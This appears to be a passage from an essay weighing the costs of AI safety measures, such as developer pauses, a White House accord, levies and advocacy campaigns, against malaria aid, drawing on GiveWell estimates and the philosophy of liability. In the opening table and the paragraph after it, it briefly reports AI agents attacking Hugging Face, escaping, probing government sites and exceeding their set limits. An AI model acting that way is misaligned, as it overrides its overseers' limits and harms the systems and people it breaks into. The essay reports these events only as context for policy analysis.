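Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is the clearest example of a company acting without an emergency. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that no safety incident prompted it. The company moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. Smaller research runs continue. It is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to help build the next one.

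| Cost (2026) | What pushed the company | What the company chose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, June | A government demand | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the publicity that followed | Which runs to stop and for how long |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | Another escape, or the probing of government sites | When to resume |
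| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests, with regulators and the press watching | Whether to release |
| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, but growing public and political concern | Almost everything |

It is unclear how much of this developers would have done unprompted. A model that exceeds the limits set for it is difficult to sell, and releasing one after the summer's break-ins would have invited lawsuits and hearings, so OpenAI had selfish reasons for most of what it did. Anthropic's choice seems more voluntary, although it came eleven days after its shares began trading and four weeks after an election in which many voters were thinking about AI.

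The delay may also be the largest cost on the list. If Anthropic loses 5 percent of what it would have earned in six weeks, that is about $375 million, or 375 times the largest fine for a single violation in California. If the extra safety work lets the company sell to more cautious customers, the delay may end up costing nothing.

In September Amodei also committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators' work takes up staff time and can embarrass the company. WPXI reports that METR, which Anthropic had invited to review internal data and interview staff, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

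Funding for outside researchers has been modest by comparison. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into an AI Safety Fund for independent research. At its 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic alone takes in that much in under an hour and a half.

### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a broader, voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies pay for all of these measures, and the agreement gives no court or regulator the power to enforce it.

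CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The controls are meant partly to keep models out of computer systems they aren't supposed to enter, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

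Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted binding government standards and mandatory audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also finds a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI audits and might gain from stricter rules, but Bullock raised much the same problem about Anthropic's bill.

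The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the six companies would already have auditors and committees in place, so a rule requiring these would add little to their costs.

### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | When the developer pays | How certain the payment is | Whom it reaches | How well it fits moral liability |
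|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laws | Before harm | High if fines exceed what a company saves by cheating | Companies that sell or operate where the law applies | Fairly well, since the careless have more to fix |
| Levy | Before harm | High, as with other taxes | Companies with revenue or training in the country | Poorly, unless the rate depends on safety |
| Superfund | Usually after harm | Low until courts settle who owes what | Companies that the government can sue | Well for those who caused damage, less well if they took care |
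| Market pressure | At any time | Low | Companies whose customers, investors or staff care | Depends on whom the public notices |
| Voluntary promises | Before harm | Low, since a company can change its mind | Only those who sign | Badly, since the careless can refuse |

No instrument reaches every developer. Europe can charge an American company because the company wants European customers, but neither Europe nor the United States has much leverage over a Chinese developer that sells only at home. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so a six-week delay uses up at least a ninth of it. He treats this short lead as a reason to slow development rather than stop it. The short lead doesn't justify skipping monitors, audits or better isolation, which cost money but need not delay training for long.

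Safety laws and levies are the surest ways to make developers pay before any harm occurs. They apply to careful and careless companies alike, which can look unfair to anyone who thinks that only the culpable should pay, but the same rule can cost a careless company much more. If a law requires $300 million of precautions, a developer that already spends that much pays only for some extra paperwork, while one that has been spending $50 million must find another $250 million. On the duty account, this is close to what each of them owed anyway.

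A 1 percent levy would take $650 million from each of two companies with $65 billion each in revenue, even if one of them had ignored every warning. The government could instead charge 0.5 percent to companies that pass an audit and 2 percent to those that fail, giving these companies bills of $325 million or $1.3 billion. The auditor's opinion could then change a company's bill by $975 million, so it would matter a great deal who chose the auditor.

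## What prevention costs the bystander, compared with aid

A 1 percent levy on AI revenue would itself cost donors nothing, but persuading a legislature to pass it takes money that could have bought malaria nets. The campaign could be a much better or much worse use of that money than the nets, depending on its cost and its chance of success.

### The arithmetic

Imagine a dam above a large town. Lowering the water would prevent 1,000 expected deaths and cost the owner $10 million. Campaigners can spend $500,000 on lawyers, engineers and advertisements for an even chance of making him lower it. A second town, beside a river, faces a flood just as deadly, and an embankment there would also cost $10 million.

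The comparison needs five quantities:

- **B** is the number of lives saved if prevention happens, here 1,000.
- **d** is the prevention cost charged to the owner, here $10 million.
- **a** is the campaign cost, here $500,000.
- **p** is the chance that the campaign succeeds, here 0.5.
- **L** is the liability discount, the weight given to the owner's loss.

The campaigners spend a whether they win or lose. With probability p the owner also loses d, which counts as L × d. The expected number of lives saved is p × B, so

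cost per expected life = (a + p L d) / (p B)

If the owner's loss doesn't count (L = 0), the campaign costs $500,000 for 500 expected lives, or $1,000 a life. The embankment costs $10,000 a life. If his loss counts in full (L = 1), it adds an expected $5 million, and the campaign costs $11,000 a life. The two options cost the same per life at L = 0.9.

If the owner's loss counts for nothing (L = 0), the campaign beats the embankment when a / (p B) < d / B, so **charging the owner is better when a / p < d**. Here a / p is the average cost of a success. With an even chance, campaigners need two attempts on average, so a success costs them $1 million, far below the $10 million it would cost to do the work themselves. If the owner's loss counts for something, the rule becomes a / p < (1 − L) d.

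If the owner hires lobbyists and his own engineers to oppose the campaign, the campaigners have to spend $6 million for a one-in-ten chance of success. Each success then costs $60 million on average, or $60,000 per life, even if the owner's loss isn't counted.

| Option | a | p | L | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embankment at the river | – | – | – | $10,000 |
| Cheap campaign | $0.5 million | 0.5 | 0 | $1,000 |
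| Cheap campaign | $0.5 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | $6,000 |
| Cheap campaign | $0.5 million | 0.5 | 0.9 | $10,000 |
| Cheap campaign | $0.5 million | 0.5 | 1 | $11,000 |
| Owner fights back | $6 million | 0.1 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Owner fights back | $6 million | 0.1 | 1 | $70,000 |

When the owner fights this hard, it would be cheaper to give him the $10 million and ask him to lower the water. That would protect the town this year, but other dam owners would learn that they can get paid for overfilling their reservoirs.

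The prevention cost drops out of the formula when L = 0, but it still affects campaigners because the owner resists harder when precautions cost him more. If they cost $10 million, cutting the campaign's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1 saves him an expected $4 million, so he would pay lobbyists up to that much to do it. If they cost $10 billion, he would pay up to $4 billion. A large d therefore tends to raise a and lower p, even for someone who has no sympathy for the owner.

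### What aid costs now

The river town is a useful comparison but not the one a donor faces, because she can save lives for less than $10,000 each. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, estimates what its grants achieve. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a page updated in September 2025, gives averages for the grants it directed to four programs between 2022 and 2024:

| Program | Cost of the service | Estimated cost per life saved |
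|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash for parents who have infants vaccinated | $146 per infant | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

On these figures, it takes about 900 nets to save one life, since most children who get a net would have survived without it. These are estimates, but they draw on many studies of nets and malaria medicine, and GiveWell calls the evidence for both exceptionally strong.

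GiveWell's longer record gives a similar cost per life saved. By May 2026, it had directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention, enough to save an estimated 235,000 lives (GiveWell, 2026), or about $4,300 per life.

The price may soon rise. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) announced in November that it and the foundation Good Ventures would give a further $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2027 and 2028. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) acknowledges that more money lowers the cost-effectiveness of the next grant, because the best opportunities get filled first, but he still expects GiveWell to find far more good opportunities than it can fund.

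If aid costs $5,000 a life, the campaign at the dam is much cheaper when L = 0, at $1,000 a life. But it becomes a worse choice than aid once L exceeds 0.4, well before the 0.9 at which it becomes worse than the embankment. Someone who gives the owner's loss half weight should buy nets first, then protect the town below the dam, and then the town by the river.

### How to count other people's money

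GiveWell has faced much the same accounting problem, because governments and drug companies often pay for part of what its charities do. *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains GiveWell's approach with an imaginary charity that buys $5,000 of magic pills. This causes the government to spend another $5,000 on distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have spent its money on something that saved 250 lives.

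GiveWell first counted everyone's costs equally, which gives $10 a life. Later, because the government's money would otherwise have done half as much good, it halved the government's costs, which gives $7.50. Since 2017 it has counted only the charity's $5,000 but subtracted the 250 lives the government would have saved anyway, which gives $6.67.

The first two methods are the formula with L at 1 and 0.5. The third has no discount, but it accounts for what the other payer would have done with the money, and an estimate for a campaign against a developer should do the same. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) treats a dollar that a government would otherwise have spent as worth about 5 percent as much as a dollar spent on malaria medicine. Suppose the same is true of the dam owner's $10 million. Spent on malaria medicine, it would save 2,500 lives, so he would have saved 125. A successful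 campaign then saves 875 lives instead of 1,000, which raises the campaign's cost from $1,000 to about $1,140 a life.

That is a small change, because most companies don't spend their profits on saving children. But if the owner had been about to give the whole $10 million to a malaria charity, taking it from him to lower the water would lead to 1,500 more deaths than letting him donate it. His guilt doesn't change this, because the children who would have received the medicine are not liable for anything.

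GiveWell also checks whether someone else would have paid for a program. It put the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would fund it instead at 20 percent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. This is one important reason it rated the same malaria medicine at about 30 times the value of giving people cash in Sokoto and about 11 times in Togo.

The same correction applies to campaigns against AI developers. If a company has a 65 percent chance of switching on its monitors without any pressure, a campaign that is certain to work adds only 35 percentage points. So p in the formula must be the *increase* in the chance of prevention. A developer that has just had an embarrassing accident is easy to pressure, but it is also the most likely to fix the problem without pressure.

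These probabilities are uncertain even for malaria. When a reader asked whether GiveWell had chosen its figures arbitrarily, a staff member replied that they were necessarily subjective guesses. GiveWell also revises them. Its *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad* (2025) puts the risk of crowding out other funders at 10 percent, down from an earlier estimate of 30 percent.

### Aid can draw in money too

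A donor to global health can also use other people's money. In GiveWell's 2018 figures, governments and drug companies bore about 60 percent of the costs of the deworming programs that the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative supported. GiveWell thought most of this money would otherwise have done less good, so its estimate of the charity's cost-effectiveness was twice as high as when it counted all costs equally. Accounting for other funders lowered its estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation by about 20 percent, because they would have bought some of the nets themselves.

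Vaccines work in a similar way. GiveWell has promised Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries, up to $214 million from Coefficient Giving. *Gavi Secures $214m to Reverse Malaria Vaccine Funding Cuts* (Addeh, 2026) reports that the grant, if Gavi's board approves it, could extend support for the malaria vaccine from 70 to 85 percent of eligible children in the worst-affected areas. Recipient countries pay part of the price of the doses.

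Donors can also campaign for aid. Suppose $2 million of lobbying has a one-in-ten chance of persuading a rich government to add $100 million to programs that save a life for $5,000. The extra money would save 20,000 lives, so the lobbying costs $1,000 for each expected life, the same as the cheap campaign in the dam example. This example is generous, since governments rarely spend aid as well as GiveWell does, but so was the dam example.

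The budget route therefore has to compare one campaign with another, not a campaign with a donation of nets.

### Campaigns that made others pay

Campaigners have made companies pay for prevention before, and one of the closest precedents is a lawsuit over lead paint. In 2000, Santa Clara County in California sued paint manufacturers for promoting lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was poisonous. Other cities and counties joined the case, and a judge later ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion towards removing the paint from old houses. The companies appealed and settled in 2019 for $305 million.

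This money was for prevention, since it would protect children the paint had not yet harmed. But the case took nineteen years, and the companies also fought it outside court. They backed a ballot measure that would have had California's taxpayers borrow $2 billion, partly for the same work, and then withdrew it. Rhode Island had won a similar verdict against paint companies, but its supreme court overturned it in 2008. With one win and one loss, p looks respectable. But when a danger may arrive within a few years, winning after nineteen years is little better than losing.

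Campaigns for new lead laws have been quicker. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity founded in 2020, buys paint from shops in poorer countries, sends it to laboratories and takes the results to regulators and manufacturers. Its first success was in Malawi, where the authorities agreed to start monitoring paint for lead. Manufacturers have to pay for lead-free ingredients, but these usually cost little, so most have less reason to resist than the American companies did.

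It is fairly easy to test whether the paint on sale has less lead in it, but harder to estimate how many children the charity has protected, because that depends on how much paint children swallow and how soon the government would have acted anyway. If the charity brought a law forward by ten years, it did twice as much good as if it brought the law forward by five.

Animal welfare groups have used publicity instead of law to press supermarkets and restaurant chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and hundreds of companies promised to do so. In 2019, Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities compared the cost of campaigns for hens and meat chickens with the number of birds the promises covered, allowing for broken promises. He estimated that each dollar affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life. The range is wide because nobody knew how many companies would keep their promises or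 how long the changes would last. The estimate also doesn't measure how much better a hen's life is without a cage.

Food companies are vulnerable to this pressure because they sell to the public, and a rival that has already promised to change makes the others look bad. AI developers also care about their reputations, but a shopper can check an egg box much more easily than a user can check whether a company monitors its tests.

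Estimates for tobacco taxes are more reliable than those for hens or lead because economists can study many tax rises. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10 percent rise in price reduces tobacco consumption by about 4 percent in rich countries and about 5 percent in poorer ones. These figures measure the effect of a tax after it has passed, so they help us estimate B but are little help in estimating p.

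The Philippines raised its tobacco taxes sharply at the end of 2012, despite a powerful industry. Smoking fell from about 28 percent of adults in 2009 to about 23 percent in 2015. The tax probably explains some of this fall. But campaigners can claim only some of the credit, because smoking may already have been declining and some politicians supported the tax to raise money for public health care. Tobacco taxes also differ from the dam because smokers, the people the tax is supposed to protect, bear much of the cost.

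These examples probably make campaigning look easier than it is, since people write more about campaigns that won. Each also involved a plain harm and a well-known remedy, whether lead-free paint or a higher price. A campaign for monitoring tests resembles these cases because developers know how to do it, but a campaign for making much more capable AI systems safe has no equally obvious demand to make, since nobody yet knows how.

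### The value of a small chance

Funders sometimes calculate how much a small chance of changing a law is worth. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, which wants to repeal the Jones Act, a law that reserves shipping between American ports for American ships. The letter quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, whose global health and wellbeing teams require each dollar to produce 1,000 units of benefit. He calculates that, by that standard, a 1 percent chance of repealing the act ten years early would be worth spending $1.7 million on.

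This applies the a / p rule. If a 1 percent chance of success is worth $1.7 million, certain success is worth $170 million, and a campaign with a one-in-ten chance is worth up to $17 million. The calculation gives the most it is worth paying, but it can't show that any particular donation would buy a 1 percent chance, and people have tried to repeal the Jones Act for a century without success.

Experienced evaluators disagree about work like this. Coefficient Giving compared its estimates of its own grants with GiveWell's and found that they differed by a factor of 1.27 in 2022 but by roughly 3 in 2025. Many of the grants were for policy or research, where a few big successes have to make up for many failures, and GiveWell is more sceptical of such bets. A campaign that costs $2,000 a life on one organisation's estimate could therefore cost $6,000 on the other's, which would make it less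 cost-effective than nets.

For AI, both p and B are guesses. Suppose a campaign for a safety law costs $63 million, about as much as the largest pro-regulation group spent on the 2026 midterm elections. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, and ignoring the developers' costs for the moment, each expected life would cost as follows:

| Increase in the law's chance of passing | Cut in the risk of extinction if it passes | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
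|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | $79 |
| 5 points | 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | $1,575 |
| 1 point | 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | $7,875 |
| 5 points | 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 | $15,750 |
| 1 point | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 | $787,500 |

The best row is about 10,000 times as good as the worst, and informed people could defend any row. If the campaign raises the law's chances by 5 percentage points, it matches aid at $5,000 a life only if the law cuts the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 32,000. That may sound modest to someone who puts the total risk at 10 percent, but it is impossible for someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000, because the cut would be larger than the risk itself.

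The developers' costs matter more here than in the dam case because a national law costs much more than the campaign for it. Suppose the law costs the industry $1 billion a year for ten years. The cost per life in the second row is then $1,575 if L = 0, about $2,800 if L = 0.1, and about $14,100 if L = 1. The campaign has a lower cost per life than aid only if L is below about 0.27. So someone who counts a liable company's losses half as much as other people's (L = 0.5) should still prefer nets, unless the law would save more lives or cost less than assumed here.

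### Nature does not lobby

Malaria has no political donors, while AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence the rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares two networks of super PACs, American groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
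| Main backers | Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | The investor Marc Andreessen and other technology figures |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Leading the Future seems to have had the better election, with a success rate of about 85 percent. But it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly taken a position on AI. Supporting candidates who would have won anyway may make them grateful, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress. To know what either group achieved, we would need to know how its candidates would have done without the money.

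The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where the candidates included Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis of campaign finance records in The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. NDTV Profit gives $15 million for him and $8 million against. Bores lost, so by NDTV Profit's figures the side that wanted stricter rules spent nearly twice as much and gained nothing, at least directly. He thinks the fight drew attention to AI as an issue.

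By the general election, the industry's money had become something of an embarrassment. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank in late October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the original analysis, links the groups' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a new group close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, though NDTV Profit puts the figure at $4.1 million. The group's candidate, Darline Graham, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "just kryptonite for a campaign".

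In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. This mood may have raised p more than any donation could. But if voters' anger is going to produce a law anyway, a donation now adds little to the law's chances.

The industry could also spend far more. If a law would cost developers $10 billion over ten years, lowering its chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $100 million to them, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent. Super PACs are only part of the industry's political influence. Companies also employ lobbyists all year, while the public's attention moves on after an election.

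But the companies don't all want the same thing. Public First's money comes partly from Anthropic's side of the industry, so one developer's backers are paying for a campaign to regulate developers in general. A bystander who agrees with Public First benefits from their money as well as her own, but she risks ending up in support of the rules Anthropic finds acceptable. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill made that complaint.

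Aid has opponents too. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* describes frozen payments and terminated projects after changes to foreign aid early that year, and GiveWell approved 25 grants worth $53 million to meet urgent needs created by the cuts. A campaign for aid has to persuade politicians who would rather spend the money at home, but it rarely has to defeat companies that would lose billions if it succeeded.

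### Risk that moves to a rival

Making one AI developer pay for prevention might increase the danger from its rivals. If safety work raises the price of its product or delays its release, some of its customers will switch to those rivals, and investors may follow.

Suppose a campaign makes one developer remove a risk that amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, but half the developer's business moves to a rival that is as dangerous as the developer used to be. The extra business causes 500 expected deaths, so the campaign saves 500 lives instead of 1,000, and the cost per life saved doubles from $1,000 to $2,000. If the rival is twice as dangerous for the same amount of business, the campaign saves nobody, and if more than half of the business moves to that rival, the campaign causes more deaths than it prevents.

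A donor who buys nets faces no such problem. Insecticide-treated nets kill mosquitoes, so they tend to protect the neighbours as well.

How much risk shifts to rivals depends on the precaution. OpenAI could run monitors on its internal tests without losing many customers, since monitoring hardly changes what they buy. A six-week delay would give rivals time to catch up, though it might also make them less hurried. Companies also sometimes copy each other's precautions, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's promise to host evaluators, and then pressure on one company protects people from the risks both companies impose.

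Campaigners can reduce the problem by asking for a rule that covers every developer. But then they face the whole industry's lobbyists instead of one company's, and a national law still leaves out developers abroad. They may have to choose between a cheap campaign that shifts some of the risk to other developers and an expensive one that removes more of it. In the example, campaigning against one developer at $2,000 a life is still better than campaigning against all of them at $60,000.

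Prevention can remain cheaper than aid even if a fair amount of the risk moves elsewhere. If a campaign initially costs $1,000 per life saved, 80 percent of the risk would have to move before the campaign became as expensive as nets at $5,000 per life. A campaign that starts at $4,000 per life loses its advantage if only 20 percent of the risk moves.

### Whether poverty is a natural harm

The comparison assumes that a reckless dam owner wrongs people, whereas nobody wrongs those who die of malaria. The parasite doesn't wrong them, but they die mainly because they are poor, and some philosophers think that other people are to blame for their poverty.

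Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries design and impose international rules that foreseeably keep many millions of people in severe poverty, although other feasible rules would not. For instance, anyone who seizes power in a country can sell its oil to foreign companies and borrow money in its name. This makes seizing power more rewarding and may leave the population to repay the debt. On Pogge's view, rich countries that uphold such rules violate a duty not to harm the poor, which most people take more seriously than a duty to help them.

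The philosopher Mathias Risse objects that poverty has fallen enormously over the past two centuries, so we can hardly say that the global order has harmed the poor as a whole. Pogge answers that we should compare the present order with the better arrangements that could have been chosen, not with the past. A slave owner whose slaves eat better than their grandparents did still wrongs them, because he could have chosen a better arrangement.

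Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland take a middle position in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016). They distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and place *enabling* harm, such as removing an obstacle that was protecting someone, between the two. They think affluent people have some responsibilities because they contribute to poverty, but that these may be weaker than Pogge supposes, since much of what affluent people do enables harm or adds to harm that would have happened anyway. For example, a government that buys oil from a dictator probably makes it easier for him to rule, but he is the one who spends the money on his army.

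If Pogge is right, the liability discount applies to aid too. Money a campaign gets from rich governments to buy nets would come from liable parties, so the moral route would give AI no special advantage. The budget route would be unaffected, although campaigners would still have to make rich countries pay, and no court can order those countries to compensate the world's poor.

Pogge's argument also implies that a donor may not be a bystander to poverty. A citizen of a rich country who votes for its trade policies and buys its cheap fuel may be partly liable for poverty, in which case her gift to a malaria charity pays part of what she owes. She is probably much less responsible for AI risk, unless she works for a developer or owns a good deal of its stock. That difference could be a reason to put aid first.

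We can identify who causes many particular harms without settling the dispute about the global order. Poor children who swallow lead paint, for example, are victims of identifiable manufacturers. A charity that gets those manufacturers to change their ingredients helps the global poor by making the people who endanger them pay for the change.

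## Whether costs to developers count, and who bears them in the end

Whether a safety law that costs developers $10 billion is worthwhile can depend on how much weight their costs get. Premise 5 gives those costs less weight than other people's because developers are liable. This helps the argument only if a liable person's loss matters less and if liable people are the ones who bear the loss. They may not be, because a company can pass its costs on to customers and staff who have done nothing wrong.

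### How much a liable person's loss counts

Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, count everyone's well-being equally, so they would count the dam owner's loss in full. They might still make him pay, to keep other owners careful, but his recklessness wouldn't reduce how much his loss counts. A second position is that his loss counts less the more he is at fault. A third is that it doesn't count at all up to the most he is liable to bear, and counts in full above that.

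Most philosophers of self-defence reject the utilitarian position. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) imagines a defender who can stop an attacker by shooting her in the arm or the leg. The shot to the leg would injure a bystander but still do less harm overall. If only the total mattered, the defender would have to aim at the leg, which Lazar thinks is clearly wrong. He concludes that defenders should do the least "morally weighted harm", with the attacker's interests discounted.

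But the discount can't be total. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, describes a victim who can save her life either by killing a highly culpable attacker or by stopping him in a way that leaves a bystander with a painful bruise. She should bruise the bystander, whereas if the attacker's death counted for nothing, she should kill him instead.

Another of McMahan's cases gives a rough idea of the size of the discount. Ten culpable people are about to kill 100 innocent ones. A third party can kill all ten, which has a 99 percent chance of saving the 100, or kill one of them, which is certain to save the 100 but also kills two bystanders. McMahan thinks the third party should kill the ten. On this view, nine extra deaths among the guilty, plus one expected death among the 100, matter less than the deaths of two bystanders. If deaths simply add up, a guilty life has less than one-ninth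 the weight of an innocent one. If killing a bystander is twice as bad as failing to save someone, the weight could be as high as a third. The weights may be different for money than for lives.

The laws of war come closest to giving liable people no weight. Lazar notes that when commanders choose between targets of similar military value, the rule requires them to minimise harm to civilians but not to soldiers. McMahan argues in *Proportionate Defense* that even soldiers who are liable to be killed have some protection. He doubts that an army may gas the defenders of an unimportant building if they will suffer a week of agony before they die.

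A liable person's loss may also matter when a rescuer chooses whom to save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses someone who has time to save only one of two victims. He can save Alice by killing the man attacking her, or Vicky by scaring her attacker away with a loud noise. He can save Alice only by killing, but he can save a life without killing anyone, so it seems he should save Vicky. A donor who can save as many people with nets as by ruining a reckless dam owner has a similar reason to buy the nets.

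### A polluter who would go bankrupt

McMahan's test of narrow proportionality limits the harm that a person can be liable to bear. Wide proportionality, the test for harm to people who are not liable, is stricter. McMahan thinks harming them is proportionate only if it prevents substantially greater harm.

The two tests can apply to the same person. If a man is liable to lose a certain amount but stopping the danger requires him to lose more, the excess must be justified in the same way as harm to an innocent person. McMahan calls the two justifications together a *combined justification*.

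Suppose the owner of a tannery knows that his waste is poisoning the river and will probably kill people in the town downstream. A filter would stop the poisoning but cost $10 million, which is everything he has. The townspeople could protect themselves equally well by spending $3 million on a pipe to bring in clean water. A court can order him to install the filter but cannot make him pay for the pipe.

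| How his loss counts | What his $10 million counts as | Better option, if only he and the town matter |
|---|---|---|
| In full | $10 million | Pipe |
| By fault, with a weight of 0.2 because he is reckless | $2 million | Filter |
| By fault, with a weight of 0.6 because he was only slightly careless | $6 million | Pipe |
| Nothing up to a limit of $8 million, then in full | $2 million | Filter by simple addition, but see below |

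In the last row, he would lose $2 million more than he is liable to lose, to spare the town a $3 million loss. The difference between those amounts isn't substantial, so on McMahan's test the excess probably isn't justified, and the town should build the pipe. If his limit were $9.5 million, the court could order the filter, since the excess would be only $500,000.

Losing your last $10 million also hurts more than losing $10 million out of a billion, which gives utilitarians another reason to prefer the pipe to bankruptcy. Some rights theorists would also hesitate to impose bankruptcy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Firth and Quong hold that even culpable attackers keep a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm when others can avoid inflicting it at low cost to themselves. In a town of 3,000, the pipe costs $1,000 per person, which might be a low cost in a rich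 town but not in a poor one.

The workers' losses may matter more than the owner's. If the tannery closes and its 200 workers lose $20,000 each before they find new jobs, they lose $4 million in total. This is more than the cost of the pipe, even if the owner's loss counts for nothing. McMahan makes a similar point about punishment, which often harms innocent people as well as the guilty. An execution may take a parent from a child.

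A reckless owner shouldn't be able to protect himself by having employees. A court can sometimes take the business away from him and keep it open. Johns-Manville, an American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it but went on operating, and a trust for the victims received a large share of its stock. An AI developer that couldn't pay for its precautions could also change hands without its staff losing their jobs, though its models would still need the precautions.

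### Who ends up paying

Most frontier developers are a long way from bankruptcy, but a charge on them can still fall on the wrong people. Economists have studied who ends up bearing such charges mainly for taxes on company profits. *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices* (Baker, Sun and Yannelis, 2020) compares prices in American shops after states changed their taxes, and estimates that customers bear 31 percent of a corporate tax, workers 38 percent and shareholders 31 percent. *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch, 2018) finds that German workers bear about half of local business taxes through lower pay. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes, more optimistically, that owners of capital bear three-quarters and workers the rest.

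Suppose that shareholders are liable enough for their losses to have a weight of 0.25, and that losses to customers and workers count in full. The average weight on a charge then depends on who bears it:

| Who bears the charge | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Shareholders bear all of it | 0.25 |
| Shareholders 75 percent, workers 25 percent | 0.44 |
| Customers 31 percent, workers 38 percent, shareholders 31 percent | 0.77 |

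In the earlier dam example, the campaign was a better use of money than nets only if the weight was below 0.4. The weight is that low if shareholders bear the whole charge, but not if workers bear a quarter of it.

Fines for past conduct are more likely to stay with shareholders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that when American companies broke environmental rules, their shares lost about as much value as the companies paid in legal penalties. Economic theory predicts this, because a company that is fined alone will lose customers if it raises its prices, and the fine doesn't raise the cost of supplying its next sale. A safety law raises every company's costs at once, so they can all charge more.

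Campaigners face a trade-off because an industry-wide rule that keeps risk from moving to a rival also makes it easier for companies to pass the cost on to their customers. A penalty on one reckless developer puts more of the cost on the people who should bear it, but lets the risk move to a rival.

If developers pass the cost of prevention on to customers, the higher price is not necessarily unjust to them. The earlier price was low partly because outsiders bore the risk, as with a polluting factory's goods. On this view, customers had no right to that discount, although losing it still leaves them with less money.

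Shareholders are not all equally liable. The founder who chose to skip a precaution bears far more responsibility than a nurse whose pension fund owns a few shares. McMahan thinks that civilians in a country fighting an unjust war may be slightly responsible for it, and so liable to small harms such as those from economic sanctions. The nurse may likewise be liable to lose a little. But if she is liable to lose $50 and loses $800, her liability does not justify the other $750.

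McMahan considers whether the nurse's other $750 should count for less because she was already liable to some loss. He isn't sure, and finds the idea disturbing in war, where it would make harming civilians easier to justify. He suggests that any discount could depend on how liable the person already is. Almost all of the nurse's $750 would then count in full, while a founder's excess losses would count for less.

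It is also disputed whether many small losses can add up to an excessive one. Frances Kamm would compare the harm to each wrongdoer with the wrong he threatens, one person at a time. On this view, if each shareholder's loss is proportionate, so is the total. McMahan doubts that this works for killing. British forces killed 650 Argentine soldiers to keep the Falkland Islands, which had 1,800 inhabitants. He thinks this may have been proportionate, but that killing another 100,000 probably would not have been, even if each was just as responsible as the 650. If he is right, a large enough total cost could also be excessive, although each shareholder pays little.

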